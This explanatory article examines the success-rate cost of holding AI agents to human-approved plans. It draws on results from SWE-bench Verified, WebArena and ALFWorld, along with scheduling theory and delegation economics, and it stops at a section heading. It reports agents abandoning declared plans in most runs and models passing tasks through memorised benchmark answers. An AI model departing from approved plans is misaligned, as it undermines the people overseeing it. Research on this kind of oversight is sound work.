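# The performance cost of holding AI agents to approved plans

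## What does it mean to hold an executor to an approved plan?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, so that it can work through a task over many steps. Its developers can let the model choose every step, or they can have a person or a checking process they trust approve a plan beforehand and then hold the agent to it. Holding the agent to a plan makes its behaviour easier to predict and inspect. Researchers have measured both losses and gains in how often the agent succeeds as a result.

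Such a system has these parts:

- The *planner* is the person or model that writes the plan.
- The *approver* is the person or trusted process that accepts the plan before execution starts. An *approved plan* is the ordered set of steps or subtasks that the approver has accepted as the way to do the task.
- The *executor* is the model or agent that carries out the steps. Often one language model both writes the plan and executes it.
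- The *scaffold* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts, the tools and the control program.

### One bug, three ways of fixing it

Django, a Python framework for building websites, had a bug in its username check. The check used a text pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames with a stray line break at the end. The fix replaces the dollar sign with a stricter end marker in two places. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces both the bug report and the fix.

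Under *free execution* the executor chooses each next step itself. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual design, the *ReAct loop*. The model writes some brief reasoning, takes one action, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. The reasoning adds to the text the model uses to choose later actions but changes nothing in the outside world. On the Django bug the model might search the code for "username", open the file with the validators, edit the pattern and stop. It may make and revise a plan along the way, but nobody approves that plan and the model doesn't have to follow it.

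An *advisory plan* is a plan in the prompt, which the executor can ignore. SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, has one built in. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases: navigate the code to find the fault, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. In the Django example, the agent would find the validators, write a test that shows a bad username getting through, change the pattern and run the test again. Liu and colleagues call this plan "only advisory and without enforcement", and the agents they studied did depart from it. With GPT-5 mini, SWE-agent often skipped reproduction on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

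An *enforced plan* is one that the surrounding program carries out step by step, so the executor cannot depart from it. *Agentless* (2024), by Xia, Deng and colleagues, describes a repair program that works this way, with three fixed phases: localisation, repair and patch validation. The program has the model narrow the search from the whole repository to a few files and then to particular functions or lines. It then requests several candidate patches for those places, followed by several tests that reproduce the reported problem. It keeps one of these tests, chosen by how they behave on the original code, and uses it with the project's existing tests to rank the patches and return the top one. The model supplies the content of each phase but does not choose which phase comes next.

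Enforcement can be coarse or fine. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes executors that range from a simple program loop calling fixed functions to a full ReAct agent that works on one step of the plan at a time. An approver who accepts "repair the username check" as a single step therefore leaves much more for the executor to decide than one who accepts "replace the dollar sign in these two patterns", even if the software enforces both plans strictly.

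*Replanning* means changing the remaining steps after seeing results. If the Django test still fails after the edit, a program that allows replanning can have the planner write new steps, while other programs continue with the old ones. Replanning complicates approval, because nobody has approved the new steps unless the program pauses and sends them to the approver.

How far a run matches the plan's steps and their order is its *adherence*. Liu and colleagues compute it from three fractions:

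- coverage: the share of planned phases that occur at all;
- order: the share of planned phases that first occur in the planned sequence;
- fidelity: the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together, which falls when the agent adds kinds of work outside the plan.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. A run that reads the Django code, edits the pattern and immediately submits covers two of four phases, has two of four in order and adds nothing, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

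*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule, under which a run keeps its plan only if every checkable step occurs in the declared order, though other actions may come in between. By that rule, agents with a plan in the prompt kept to it in only 12% to 25% of software-repair runs, depending on the model. These shares are rough. Two people who judged whether 100 household-task runs had kept their plans agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Enforcing a plan ensures that steps happen in order but not that all of them get done. On the household tasks, executors held to a fixed plan finished an average of 86% to 93% of the planned steps within their limit of 24 actions.

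### Why accept a loss

When an agent plans before it acts, a person can read, correct or refuse the plan before anything happens. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend separating planning from execution in finance, logistics and automated science, where operators need behaviour they can audit. They add that attackers find it harder to divert an agent whose steps are already fixed. Their paper is a design guide, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that fixed steps become a defect when the plan is flawed and the system cannot replan. The other main reason to hold an agent to an approved plan is that results are sometimes hard to judge. For example, a patch can pass every test and still contain a fault that no test covers. Someone who cannot assess the finished work may still be able to tell whether the steps towards it were sensible.

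Developers face the same choice between judging steps and judging results when they train models. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines *process supervision* as feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, and *outcome supervision* as feedback on the final result alone. Process supervision shapes what a model learns, whereas an enforced plan constrains what an agent does while it runs, so a system can have either without the other. OpenAI uses the term *alignment tax* for the performance that developers lose when they choose a safer method, and warns that such a tax can hinder adoption because of pressure to deploy the most capable model. In its experiments on mathematics problems, the safer method performed better, so the tax was negative. The performance that an agent loses when its developers hold it to an approved plan is one kind of alignment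 tax.

### The two benchmarks that recur

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presents a benchmark of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Software developers screened the issues, and an agent solves one when its code change passes tests it cannot see. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) presents a benchmark of 812 tasks on four self-hosted websites: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for collaborative software development and a content-management system.

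Both benchmarks score only the end result, so an agent gets no credit for following a plan. *WebAgent-R1* (2025), which trains agents on WebArena tasks, explains that evaluation on web tasks checks only whether the agent reached the goal because many different routes can lead to it.

SWE-bench Verified is also partly broken. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular implementation that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. Some of the answers were also in models' training data. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of the Django username task, produced the corrected pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark,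 and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

Faulty tests probably do limited harm to a comparison of two ways of running the same model, since they reject correct patches under both. Memorised answers are more troublesome because a model that remembers a fix can skip the search and the reproduction test and still pass. This may make free execution look better than it would on unfamiliar code. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility for some bugs that their agents fixed only without a plan.

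### Adherence cost

The *adherence cost* of a plan is the success rate under free execution minus the success rate when the executor works under the plan, in percentage points:

adherence cost = S(free) − S(plan)

Here S is the percentage of tasks completed by the same model, with the same tools, on the same tasks. The value is positive when the plan lowers success and negative when the plan raises it. The tools and prompts need to stay the same because the scaffold alone can change a score substantially. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set from the same source, depending on the scaffold.

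The formula uses free execution as its baseline, but studies also compare enforced plans with advisory ones, or enforced plans that forbid replanning with those that allow it. Oota and colleagues ran all four conditions, so it is easy to see how the choice of baseline affects the result. The table gives their success rates for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs, and the adherence cost calculated from those rates.

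| Condition | WebArena: success | WebArena: adherence cost | SWE-bench Verified: success | SWE-bench Verified: adherence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free execution (ReAct loop) | 45.5% | baseline | 38.4% | baseline |
| Advisory plan | 47.2% | −1.7 | 36.0% | +2.4 |
| Enforced plan, with replanning | 38.9% | +6.6 | 39.5% | −1.1 |
| Enforced plan, without replanning | 37.2% | +8.3 | 37.2% | +1.2 |

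On WebArena, the enforced plan without replanning scores 8.3 points lower than free execution, 10.0 points lower than the advisory plan, and 1.7 points lower than the enforced plan with replanning. Any of these figures would be misleading without its baseline. On SWE-bench Verified the differences are small, and the success rate of the enforced plan without replanning varied by about 3 points from run to run, so these results do not show whether enforcing the plan helps or hurts performance there.

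The table omits two other enforced designs from the same study, one that divides the task among workers and one that tries several plans and keeps the best attempt. Both outperformed free execution on both benchmarks. The model wrote all the plans itself, with no outside approver, so the figures measure only the effect of enforcement. An approver could improve performance by rejecting poor plans or reduce it by rejecting good but unfamiliar ones.

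Free execution is also not a fully neutral baseline, because a model without a plan still has the working habits it acquired in training. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from SWE-agent's prompt, the agent running on Devstral-small, a coding model, still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order. With two DeepSeek models, it mostly navigated and patched. The same approved plan can therefore be a large change for one model and almost no change for another. SWE-agent's default prompt includes the plan, so a score from that configuration belongs in the advisory row of such a table, even if a study presents it as the result of an unconstrained agent.

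### A bad plan, or a good plan followed too rigidly

A positive adherence cost can have two different causes. Suppose the plan for the Django bug wrongly names the login form as the place to look. An executor that follows it will fail, and the fault lies in the plan. Now suppose the plan is the standard one, but the project's test program will not start on the machine in use. A free executor would probably give up on the test and move on to the edit, while an executor held to the plan might use its whole budget on the reproduction step. In both cases the bug remains and the benchmark records a failure. Under an advisory plan, an executor may also fail because it departed from a good plan.

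Oota and colleagues make this point about success scores in general, and they took additional measurements to address it. A second model graded each plan without seeing how the run went. The researchers also ran every type of plan on every task, so that failure under one type and success under another would point to a poor choice of plan. Both methods have weaknesses. On the household tasks, the grades barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). Trying a second type of plan also gives the agent a second attempt at the task. When the researchers retried the single best type three times, the apparent advantage of choosing the right type for each task shrank to within 3 points of zero on three of the four benchmarks.

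Liu and colleagues keep the model, scaffold and tasks fixed and change only the plan, by removing, adding or reordering phases. They report that an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan at all. Their design isolates the effect of plan quality, but every plan in their study is advisory. Oota and colleagues vary the enforcement, but each executor writes its own plan. Separating the effects of plan quality and enforcement properly would require giving the same model one plan of known quality several times and changing only how strictly the plan is enforced.

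## Why can a fixed plan lower success, and why can it raise it?

Holding an executor to a plan limits its options. An ideal executor would know everything anyone could know about the task at the start and always take the best next action. If the plan's steps were the best ones, it would take them anyway, so enforcing the plan could lower its success but never raise it. When a plan does raise success, the executor must have lacked some knowledge or chosen badly with the knowledge it had.

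A fixed plan can lower success because the executor may learn something after the planner has finished, such as that the test program in the Django repair will not start. The plan may also break the task down wrongly from the start and send the executor to the login form when the fault is in the validators. Even if the executor does each step well, the steps may combine badly. The Django fix changes the same pattern in two places, so an executor whose plan reads "find a faulty pattern, then correct it" can complete both steps and leave one of the two places unfixed.

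Plans raise success when they carry knowledge that the executor lacks, such as the quirk of the dollar sign in Python regular expressions that caused the Django bug. They can also keep the executor out of dead ends and reduce wandering, meaning harmless actions that use up a limited budget of steps. Missing knowledge has to come from someone better informed, but an executor may wander less even under its own plan. An advisory plan can pass on knowledge just as well as an enforced one, so enforcement helps further only if the executor would otherwise disregard good advice.

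### Information that arrives after planning

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, work out how much flexibility can be worth in a simple case, which they also describe as a scheduling problem. A person has a deadline and a list of jobs. The person knows each job's value and how likely each possible duration is, but learns the actual duration only by doing the job. A job that overruns the deadline earns nothing, and the work stops there.

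A *nonadaptive* policy is an order of jobs fixed in advance, like an enforced plan without replanning. An *adaptive* policy chooses each next job according to the time left. A fixed order is just an adaptive policy that disregards the time left, so in every instance I of the problem the best adaptive policy earns at least as much on average as the best fixed order. The *adaptivity gap* is the largest ratio between the two over all instances:

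adaptivity gap = sup over I of ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I)

One of their examples has three jobs, each worth 1, and a deadline of one day. Job 1 takes either 0.2 or 0.6 of a day, job 2 always takes 0.8, and job 3 takes either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability for each pair of durations. A person who commits to the order 1, 2, 3 finishes two jobs if job 1 is short and one if it is long, which averages 1.5, and no other fixed order does better. An adaptive person also starts with job 1 but chooses the next job after seeing how long it took. If job 1 is short, job 2 fits exactly. If it is long, the person tries job 3, which fits half the time. This averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, or 7/6 of the value of the fixed order.

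In another example from Dean and colleagues, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 5/4. They prove that it never exceeds 4 by giving a procedure that always finds a fixed order worth at least a quarter as much as the best adaptive policy. This guarantee is loose for agent benchmarks, since a factor of 4 would allow success to fall from 80% to 20%.

The bound doesn't hold for planning in general. *Adaptivity and Approximation for Stochastic Packing Problems*, by the same three authors, considers items that use up several limited resources at once. For one version of that problem, the gap can be as large as the square root of the number of resources, according to the abstract of a talk on Microsoft's website. With 100 resources, a flexible plan could do ten times as well as a fixed one.

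The bound also depends on a rule that no one may abandon a job they have started. Suppose 20 jobs are worth 1 each, and each is equally likely to finish at once or to run past the deadline. Someone who must see every job through completes fewer than one on average, because the first long job uses up the remaining time, while someone who can drop any job that doesn't finish at once completes about ten. An enforced plan that requires the executor to complete each step before moving on has the same weakness, and limiting the effort spent on each step would remove much of it.

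An approver could keep the flexibility by approving every branch in advance, but there can be far too many to review. Dean and colleagues describe a case with two types of item, one suited to an odd remaining capacity and the other to an even one. Written out in full, the best policy for 20 items has at least 184,756 endings. The rule that generates them fits in one sentence, however, and an approver could approve that instead. *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026) studies policies that adapt only to a limited extent, similar to an agent that replans once or twice during a task.

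All these results compare the best possible policies and assume the planner knows the exact probability of every surprise. Real planners often do not know which surprises are possible, so a fixed plan may lose more in practice. But a language model under free execution may make poor use of what it learns, and so gain less from flexibility than the theory allows.

### Steps that succeed separately and fail together

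Programmers also impose task breakdowns on agents that learn by trial and error. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, studies agents that learn a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, from rewards. In the MAXQ method, the programmer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one counts as finished, and the agent learns how to do each subtask and when to start it.

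One of Dietterich's test problems is a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them. During a navigation subtask, the taxi can only drive north, south, east or west, and cannot try to pick up or put down the passenger. Limiting it to four actions instead of six reduces wandering considerably, because it cuts the number of possible ten-move sequences from about 60 million to about one million. In the experiments, every version of MAXQ performed better at the start of training than ordinary non-hierarchical learning, which Dietterich attributes to the constraints.

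The same constraints can rule out the best policy, which leads him to define two weaker standards:

- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that fit the hierarchy.
- A *recursively optimal* policy does each subtask in the way that is best for that subtask, given how the agent does the smaller subtasks within it.

MAXQ's learning algorithm reaches recursive optimality, meaning it learns the best way to do each subtask on its own, which can make the whole task take longer. In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in a left-hand room with two doors and must reach a goal in the right-hand room in as few moves as possible. The task is split into "leave the left room" and then "go to the goal". The robot is 2 moves from the goal after leaving by the upper door and 6 moves away after leaving by the lower one. Suppose it starts 2 moves from the lower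 exit and 4 from the upper one. The lower door is the best way to do the first subtask, but that route takes 8 moves in total, a third more than the 6 needed through the upper door.

The problem is the first subtask's goal, which omits what matters later. The hierarchy would equally allow a robot that always left by the upper door. If the programmer scores the exits at −2 and −6, the robot learns the best route. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives a related remedy, which is to pass the relevant facts, in this case the destination, to the subtask. Both remedies require someone to know beforehand how the steps depend on each other. They also give up some of the benefit of dividing a task into subtasks, since Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets the agent solve each subtask without regard to its context and reuse the solution elsewhere.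 An approver who reviews a plan one step at a time also relies on the steps being independent.

A natural-looking division into subtasks can fail completely. Suppose the robot may also move west, and the programmer defines the right-hand subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, by analogy with the left-hand one. From most positions the nearest way to finish is to go back through a door, so the robot moves between the rooms forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes were easy to make in his own experiments.

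Dietterich also tested a "fickle taxi" task, in which the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 shortly after the taxi sets off. A taxi that must finish its current navigation subtask drives to the old destination first. He proves that an agent that reconsiders its choices at every move, using correct estimates of what each choice is worth, does at least as well from every position as one that always finishes the current subtask.

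The proof depends on correct estimates. An agent trained only under the hierarchy has poor estimates for situations the hierarchy rarely produces, and Dietterich warns that suddenly switching it to free choice gives "quite bad" results. He therefore loosened the constraint gradually. The simulated taxi began by committing to as many as 500 consecutive moves, and he lowered that limit by 10 after each trial until the taxi could reconsider at every move. A language model may face a similar difficulty when a task takes it into situations unlike its training.

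### When to leave the choice to the executor

Economists similarly ask whether a manager should make a decision or leave it to a subordinate who may know more but want something different. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a principal (here, the approver) and an agent (the executor) who must choose one of several projects. The principal gains B from her favourite project and, on average, αB from the agent's favourite, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their aims agree. The principal finds out which project is best for her with probability E, and the agent finds out which is best for him with probability e.

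If the principal keeps the right to decide, she chooses her favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal. If she hands the right over, the agent chooses his favourite when he is informed and otherwise accepts hers. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

keeping the decision: EB + (1 − E)eαB

handing it over: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Subtracting the second from the first gives Ee(1 − α)B. Control therefore has value only when the principal and the agent are both informed and their aims differ. If the principal is uninformed, she would accept the agent's choice anyway, and if their aims agree completely, it makes no difference who chooses.

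Aghion and Tirole argue that handing over a decision changes how hard both parties work to inform themselves. An agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, and the principal has less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the principal gains 100 from her preferred project, 80 from the agent's, and nothing if neither party learns enough to choose. If she has a 50% chance of becoming informed and the agent has a 60% chance, she expects 74 if she keeps control and 68 if she gives it up. If giving up control raises the agent's chance to 90% and lowers hers to 30%, she expects 75 and spends less effort. More initiative from the agent helps her only while the fraction of her best payoff that she gets from his project (0.8 here) exceeds her own chance of becoming informed, so she should keep the decisions on which she is already very well informed.

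For language models, the point about information carries over more easily than the point about effort. How hard a model works probably depends more on its training and step budget than on a private reward for getting its way. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask him for advice, as long as the conflict between their aims is small relative to her uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. His model concerns people with interests of their own, so his findings are only a caution for approvers who refuse plans.

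A coarse plan can limit an agent without fixing every step. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a similar arrangement, in which a principal sets the range of permitted decisions and the agent chooses within it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI systems, considering how closely a system's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are and which actions are open to it. In this framework, trusting a system with every problem requires near-perfect agreement of values and complete trust in its beliefs, but delegating within a particular context can be the best choice even when the values differ significantly.

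SWE-bench Verified and WebArena score only the end result, which in effect sets α to 1. Adherence cost on these benchmarks therefore includes what an approver loses by overriding a better-informed executor, but little of what the approver gains when the two have different aims.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an approved plan has four steps, and each rests on an assumption that holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. For example, a step might assume that the tests will run on the machine in use. Under rigid execution, one false assumption ruins the task:

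S(plan) = 0.9⁴ = 65.6%

A free executor has no plan and must find the right course itself, which it does with probability g. When an assumption fails, it repairs the situation with probability r. It gets through each step if the assumption holds or if it makes the repair:

S(free) = g(0.9 + 0.1r)⁴

The adherence cost then depends on the executor:

| Finds the course (g) | Repairs a failure (r) | Free execution | Rigid plan | Adherence cost |
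|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 35.8% | 65.6% | −29.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 46.1% | 65.6% | −19.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 68.1% | 65.6% | +2.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 87.6% | 65.6% | +22.0 |

The weak executor in the top row gains about 30 points from the plan, because the plan gives it a course that it would miss half the time. The strong executor in the bottom row would usually find the course anyway, so the plan mostly just prevents repairs and lowers its success by 22 points. Even an executor that is good at repair does better without the plan only if it also finds the right course often enough on its own. That threshold is about 71% of the time for an executor with r = 0.8 and about 92% for one with r = 0.2.

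Longer plans favour free execution if nothing else changes. With ten steps, rigid execution succeeds 34.9% of the time. The weak executor's gain from the plan shrinks to 13 points, and the strong executor's loss grows to 43 points.

The result also depends on who wrote the plan, because the example assumes a planner who knows the right course. An executor that writes its own plan finds that course with probability g whether or not it must follow the plan, so rigid execution can only lower success. The loss that Oota and colleagues measured on WebArena fits this pattern. However, two of their enforced designs beat free execution, so self-written plans must be able to help in ways the example leaves out, such as reducing wandering or allowing several attempts.

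The example's most important omission is that a stronger model also writes better plans. If the improvement that produces the strong executor also raises each assumption's probability of holding from 0.9 to 0.98, rigid execution succeeds 92.2% of the time and free execution 93.5%, so the gap falls from 22 points to about 1. The example therefore doesn't show whether the gap grows with capability, which has to be measured across models of different strength.

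The example also ignores that a repair uses up steps and may introduce a fault. It treats step failures as independent, but a single mistaken belief about a codebase can undermine every step of a plan. If the plan's four assumptions hold or fail together, and one repair is enough to fix them, rigid execution succeeds 90% of the time and the strong executor 93.1%, so the adherence cost is about 3 points.

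## What happens when software enforces the plan?

The worked example used invented figures for how often an executor finds the right course and how often it repairs a failure. Oota and colleagues measured outcomes directly by running three models on four benchmarks, with and without enforced plans. They used all of SWE-bench Verified, 204 tasks from WebArena, 134 from ALFWorld and 1,341 from Mind2Web. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, and Mind2Web has multi-step tasks on many websites. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of them among the strongest of 2026.

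### Three conditions and four executors

Each model worked under three conditions, with the same tools and a limit of 24 actions per run. Under free execution, a ReAct loop received only the task. Under the advisory condition, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, and the same loop received that plan in its prompt. Under the enforced condition, the model only named the type of plan it wanted. A short program with no model in it then passed the task to an executor built for that type. There were four executors:

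- The *predefined* executor writes the whole plan at the start and carries it out in order. It reads the result of each action, but only to work out how to do the current step, and it never changes the later ones.
- The *sequential* executor does one step, reads the result and may rewrite the remaining steps.
- The *hierarchical* executor splits the task into subgoals, splits those into smaller steps and hands them to workers in the order that the resulting tree dictates.
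- The *search* executor writes up to four rival plans and runs each one from a fresh copy of the environment. A judge model, which cannot see the benchmark's answers, then keeps the most promising run.

Both the predefined and sequential executors enforce the plan, but only the sequential executor allows replanning. Oota and colleagues build on planner–executor systems from 2023 onwards, which separate planning from execution. One of these, ReWOO, separated a model's reasoning from the results its tools returned.

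The researchers also ran every executor on every task regardless of the model's choice, a procedure they call *forced dispatch*. They repeated each condition with three random seeds. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed, and the last column shows which executor did best under forced dispatch.

| Benchmark | Model | Free execution | Advisory plan | Enforced, no replanning | Enforced, replanning | Best executor |
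|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 (search) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 (search) |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 14.7 (predefined) |
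| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 57.7 (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 (hierarchical) |

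### Enforcement usually helped these models

Even the strictest executor, which never replans, beat free execution in seven of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark. Its largest gain was about 40 points, on household tasks with Gemma, the model that did worst there without a plan. It lost in the other five pairings, but by more than 3 points only with DeepSeek on WebArena, where it lost by 8.3. The adherence cost computed from that pairing alone would be high, but in most pairings rigid plans seem to help or do little harm.

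The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of enforcement, because it shows the executor that turned out best, which a developer would not know in advance. Using the hierarchical executor throughout would not require that knowledge. It beat free execution in all nine pairings outside Mind2Web, by 5.8 to 48.8 points, although its score for Qwen on WebArena varied by about 10 points from run to run. On Mind2Web it helped only Gemma. An approver could also read and accept the hierarchical executor's tree of subgoals before the work starts.

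Replanning raised success in seven pairings and lowered it in five. It helped all three models on household tasks, by 3.5 to 11.2 points, but on software repair it lowered success by 6.4 points for Qwen and 7.7 for Gemma. A planner can always keep its plan, so these losses mean that the models revised plans they should have kept or used too much of their budget on revisions. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

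The enforced executors kept their advantage on longer tasks, and it often grew. On ALFWorld, the performance of free execution and advisory plans fell sharply as tasks got longer, while that of the hierarchical and search executors fell much less. WebArena showed a similar pattern. In the worked example, longer plans favoured free execution. These results showed the opposite, probably because a weak model strays more as the task goes on, an effect that the example left out.

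The free baseline may be weak. In the same paper, Oota and colleagues cite an earlier system that completed 80.6% of ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3.5, a much older model, when it had six expert demonstrations and could refine its plan. The comparison is not controlled, but it makes 44.0% for DeepSeek look low. Some of the gain from enforcement may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly equipped ReAct loop.

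### Enforced plans often went unfinished

On software repair, the predefined and hierarchical executors almost always ran out of actions before they reached the end of the plan. The paper reports completion for one run of the benchmark. In that run, the predefined executor finished on average 1.4 of its 4.8 planned steps with DeepSeek and 1.7 of 5.5 with Qwen, and it finished the whole plan on 1% of tasks. The hierarchical executor, which scored best on this benchmark, finished about 2 of its 13.7 steps with DeepSeek.

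The executors nevertheless repaired between 30% and 44% of the bugs, so many of the repairs must have taken place during the early steps. A worker whose step is to find the fault can also fix it, and a coarse step leaves room for this, as it did in the Django example. The software-repair scores therefore measure the effect of having a program control the order of an agent's work, not the effect of carrying out a complete approved plan. The executors usually did not carry out the late steps an approver might have relied on, such as running the existing tests before submitting the patch.

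Household tasks are a better test of full compliance than Mind2Web because the predefined executor finished its whole plan on 54% to 73% of them, depending on the model, compared with less than 10% of tasks on Mind2Web. On the household tasks, its success rate was equal to or above that of free execution for all three models.

### Plans in the prompt changed little

Advisory plans raised or lowered success rates by at most 4.4 points, and the agents mostly did not follow them. Oota and colleagues report that agents kept the planned steps in order in 22% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified. Gemma's 12% on software repair falls below that range. On WebArena, agents kept to the plan in 42% to 68% of runs.

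Agents were less likely to keep longer plans. On household tasks, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. They also often failed to keep plans with subgoals. Gemma kept the order of fewer than 1% of these plans on household tasks. The rule for deciding whether a run kept its plan checks only whether a matching action took place, not whether it worked.

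A plan in the prompt is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do, even when the agent wrote it. Someone who approves such a plan is approving something that these models abandoned in most runs on three of four benchmarks.

### How much of the gain came from extra attempts?

The search executor ran 3.35 candidate plans per task on average, which gave it more chances to succeed than free execution, which had one attempt. To test how much this mattered, Oota and colleagues gave free execution three attempts per task and had the same judge model choose among them. They ran this control for DeepSeek and Qwen but not for Gemma.

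| Benchmark | Model | Free, one attempt | Free, three attempts and judge | Free, any of three succeeds | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
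| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

The column headed "any of three succeeds" counts a task as solved if at least one attempt solved it, which is the score a perfect judge would get by choosing among the attempts. On household tasks, search beat that score, so its rival plans led to better attempts than free execution produced. With DeepSeek, the difference was more than 30 points. On software repair, search had no advantage once free execution also had three attempts.

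WebArena lies between these two cases. Three free attempts solved about as many tasks as search did, but the judge often failed to pick the successful attempt. Search's advantage seems to come mostly from producing attempts that the judge could tell apart, perhaps because each followed a different plan, and much less from producing better attempts.

The hierarchical executor makes only one attempt, but it uses more computation because it calls the model repeatedly to divide the work and coordinate the workers. The researchers did not run a control that gives free execution the same amount of computation. For software repair, a rough check is to compare the hierarchical scores with those for three free attempts and a judge. The hierarchy's advantage then shrinks from 5.8 points to 3.2 for DeepSeek and from 15.1 to 2.6 for Qwen. On this benchmark, giving free execution more computation recovers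 much of the benefit of a structured plan. On household tasks with DeepSeek, the hierarchy's 84.0% remains far above the 60.0% that free execution could reach in three attempts.

The two stricter executors had no extra attempts, so comparing them with free execution is cleaner. Search also needs a fresh copy of the environment for every plan, which few real tasks provide. For example, an agent cannot place four orders in a real shop and keep only the best one. An approver would also have to accept all the plans, because the program carries out each one before choosing.

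### Plans that looked good did no better

Oota and colleagues used a model to score each plan from 0 to 3 on criteria such as whether it covered the goal, used suitable tools and ordered its steps sensibly. Gemma graded the DeepSeek and Qwen plans. It did not see how the run went, so it was roughly in the position of an approver.

The grades were a poor guide to success on household tasks. DeepSeek's plans for the sequential executor averaged a grade of 2.84 and succeeded on 64% of tasks, while its plans for the search executor averaged 2.53 and succeeded on 91%. Within each type of plan, the correlation between grade and success was at most 0.18.

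One comparison in these results comes close to varying enforcement while holding plan quality constant. DeepSeek's advisory plans also averaged 2.84, but the agent succeeded on only 48% of tasks when a ReAct loop received them in the prompt. The two conditions used different plans, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that the executor's control over the order of work, rather than the quality of the text, produced the difference.

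Plan quality may still matter. Most of the averages lie between 2.4 and 2.85 out of 3, which leaves too little variation for a strong correlation with anything. The grader was also a modest model with no experience of the household simulation. A person who knew the environment might notice that a plan sends the agent to the wrong room. The results show that a well-formed plan may not work, and that a grader that checks only form will not catch the problem.

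The models were no better than chance at choosing which type of plan suited a task. Randomly reassigning each model's choices among the tasks, while keeping the overall mix the same, changed success rates by no more than chance would. DeepSeek, for example, solved 72.1% of household tasks with its own choices and would have solved about 74.5% with shuffled ones. It generally preferred certain types of plan but showed no sign of matching them to tasks.

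### The price of a ban on replanning

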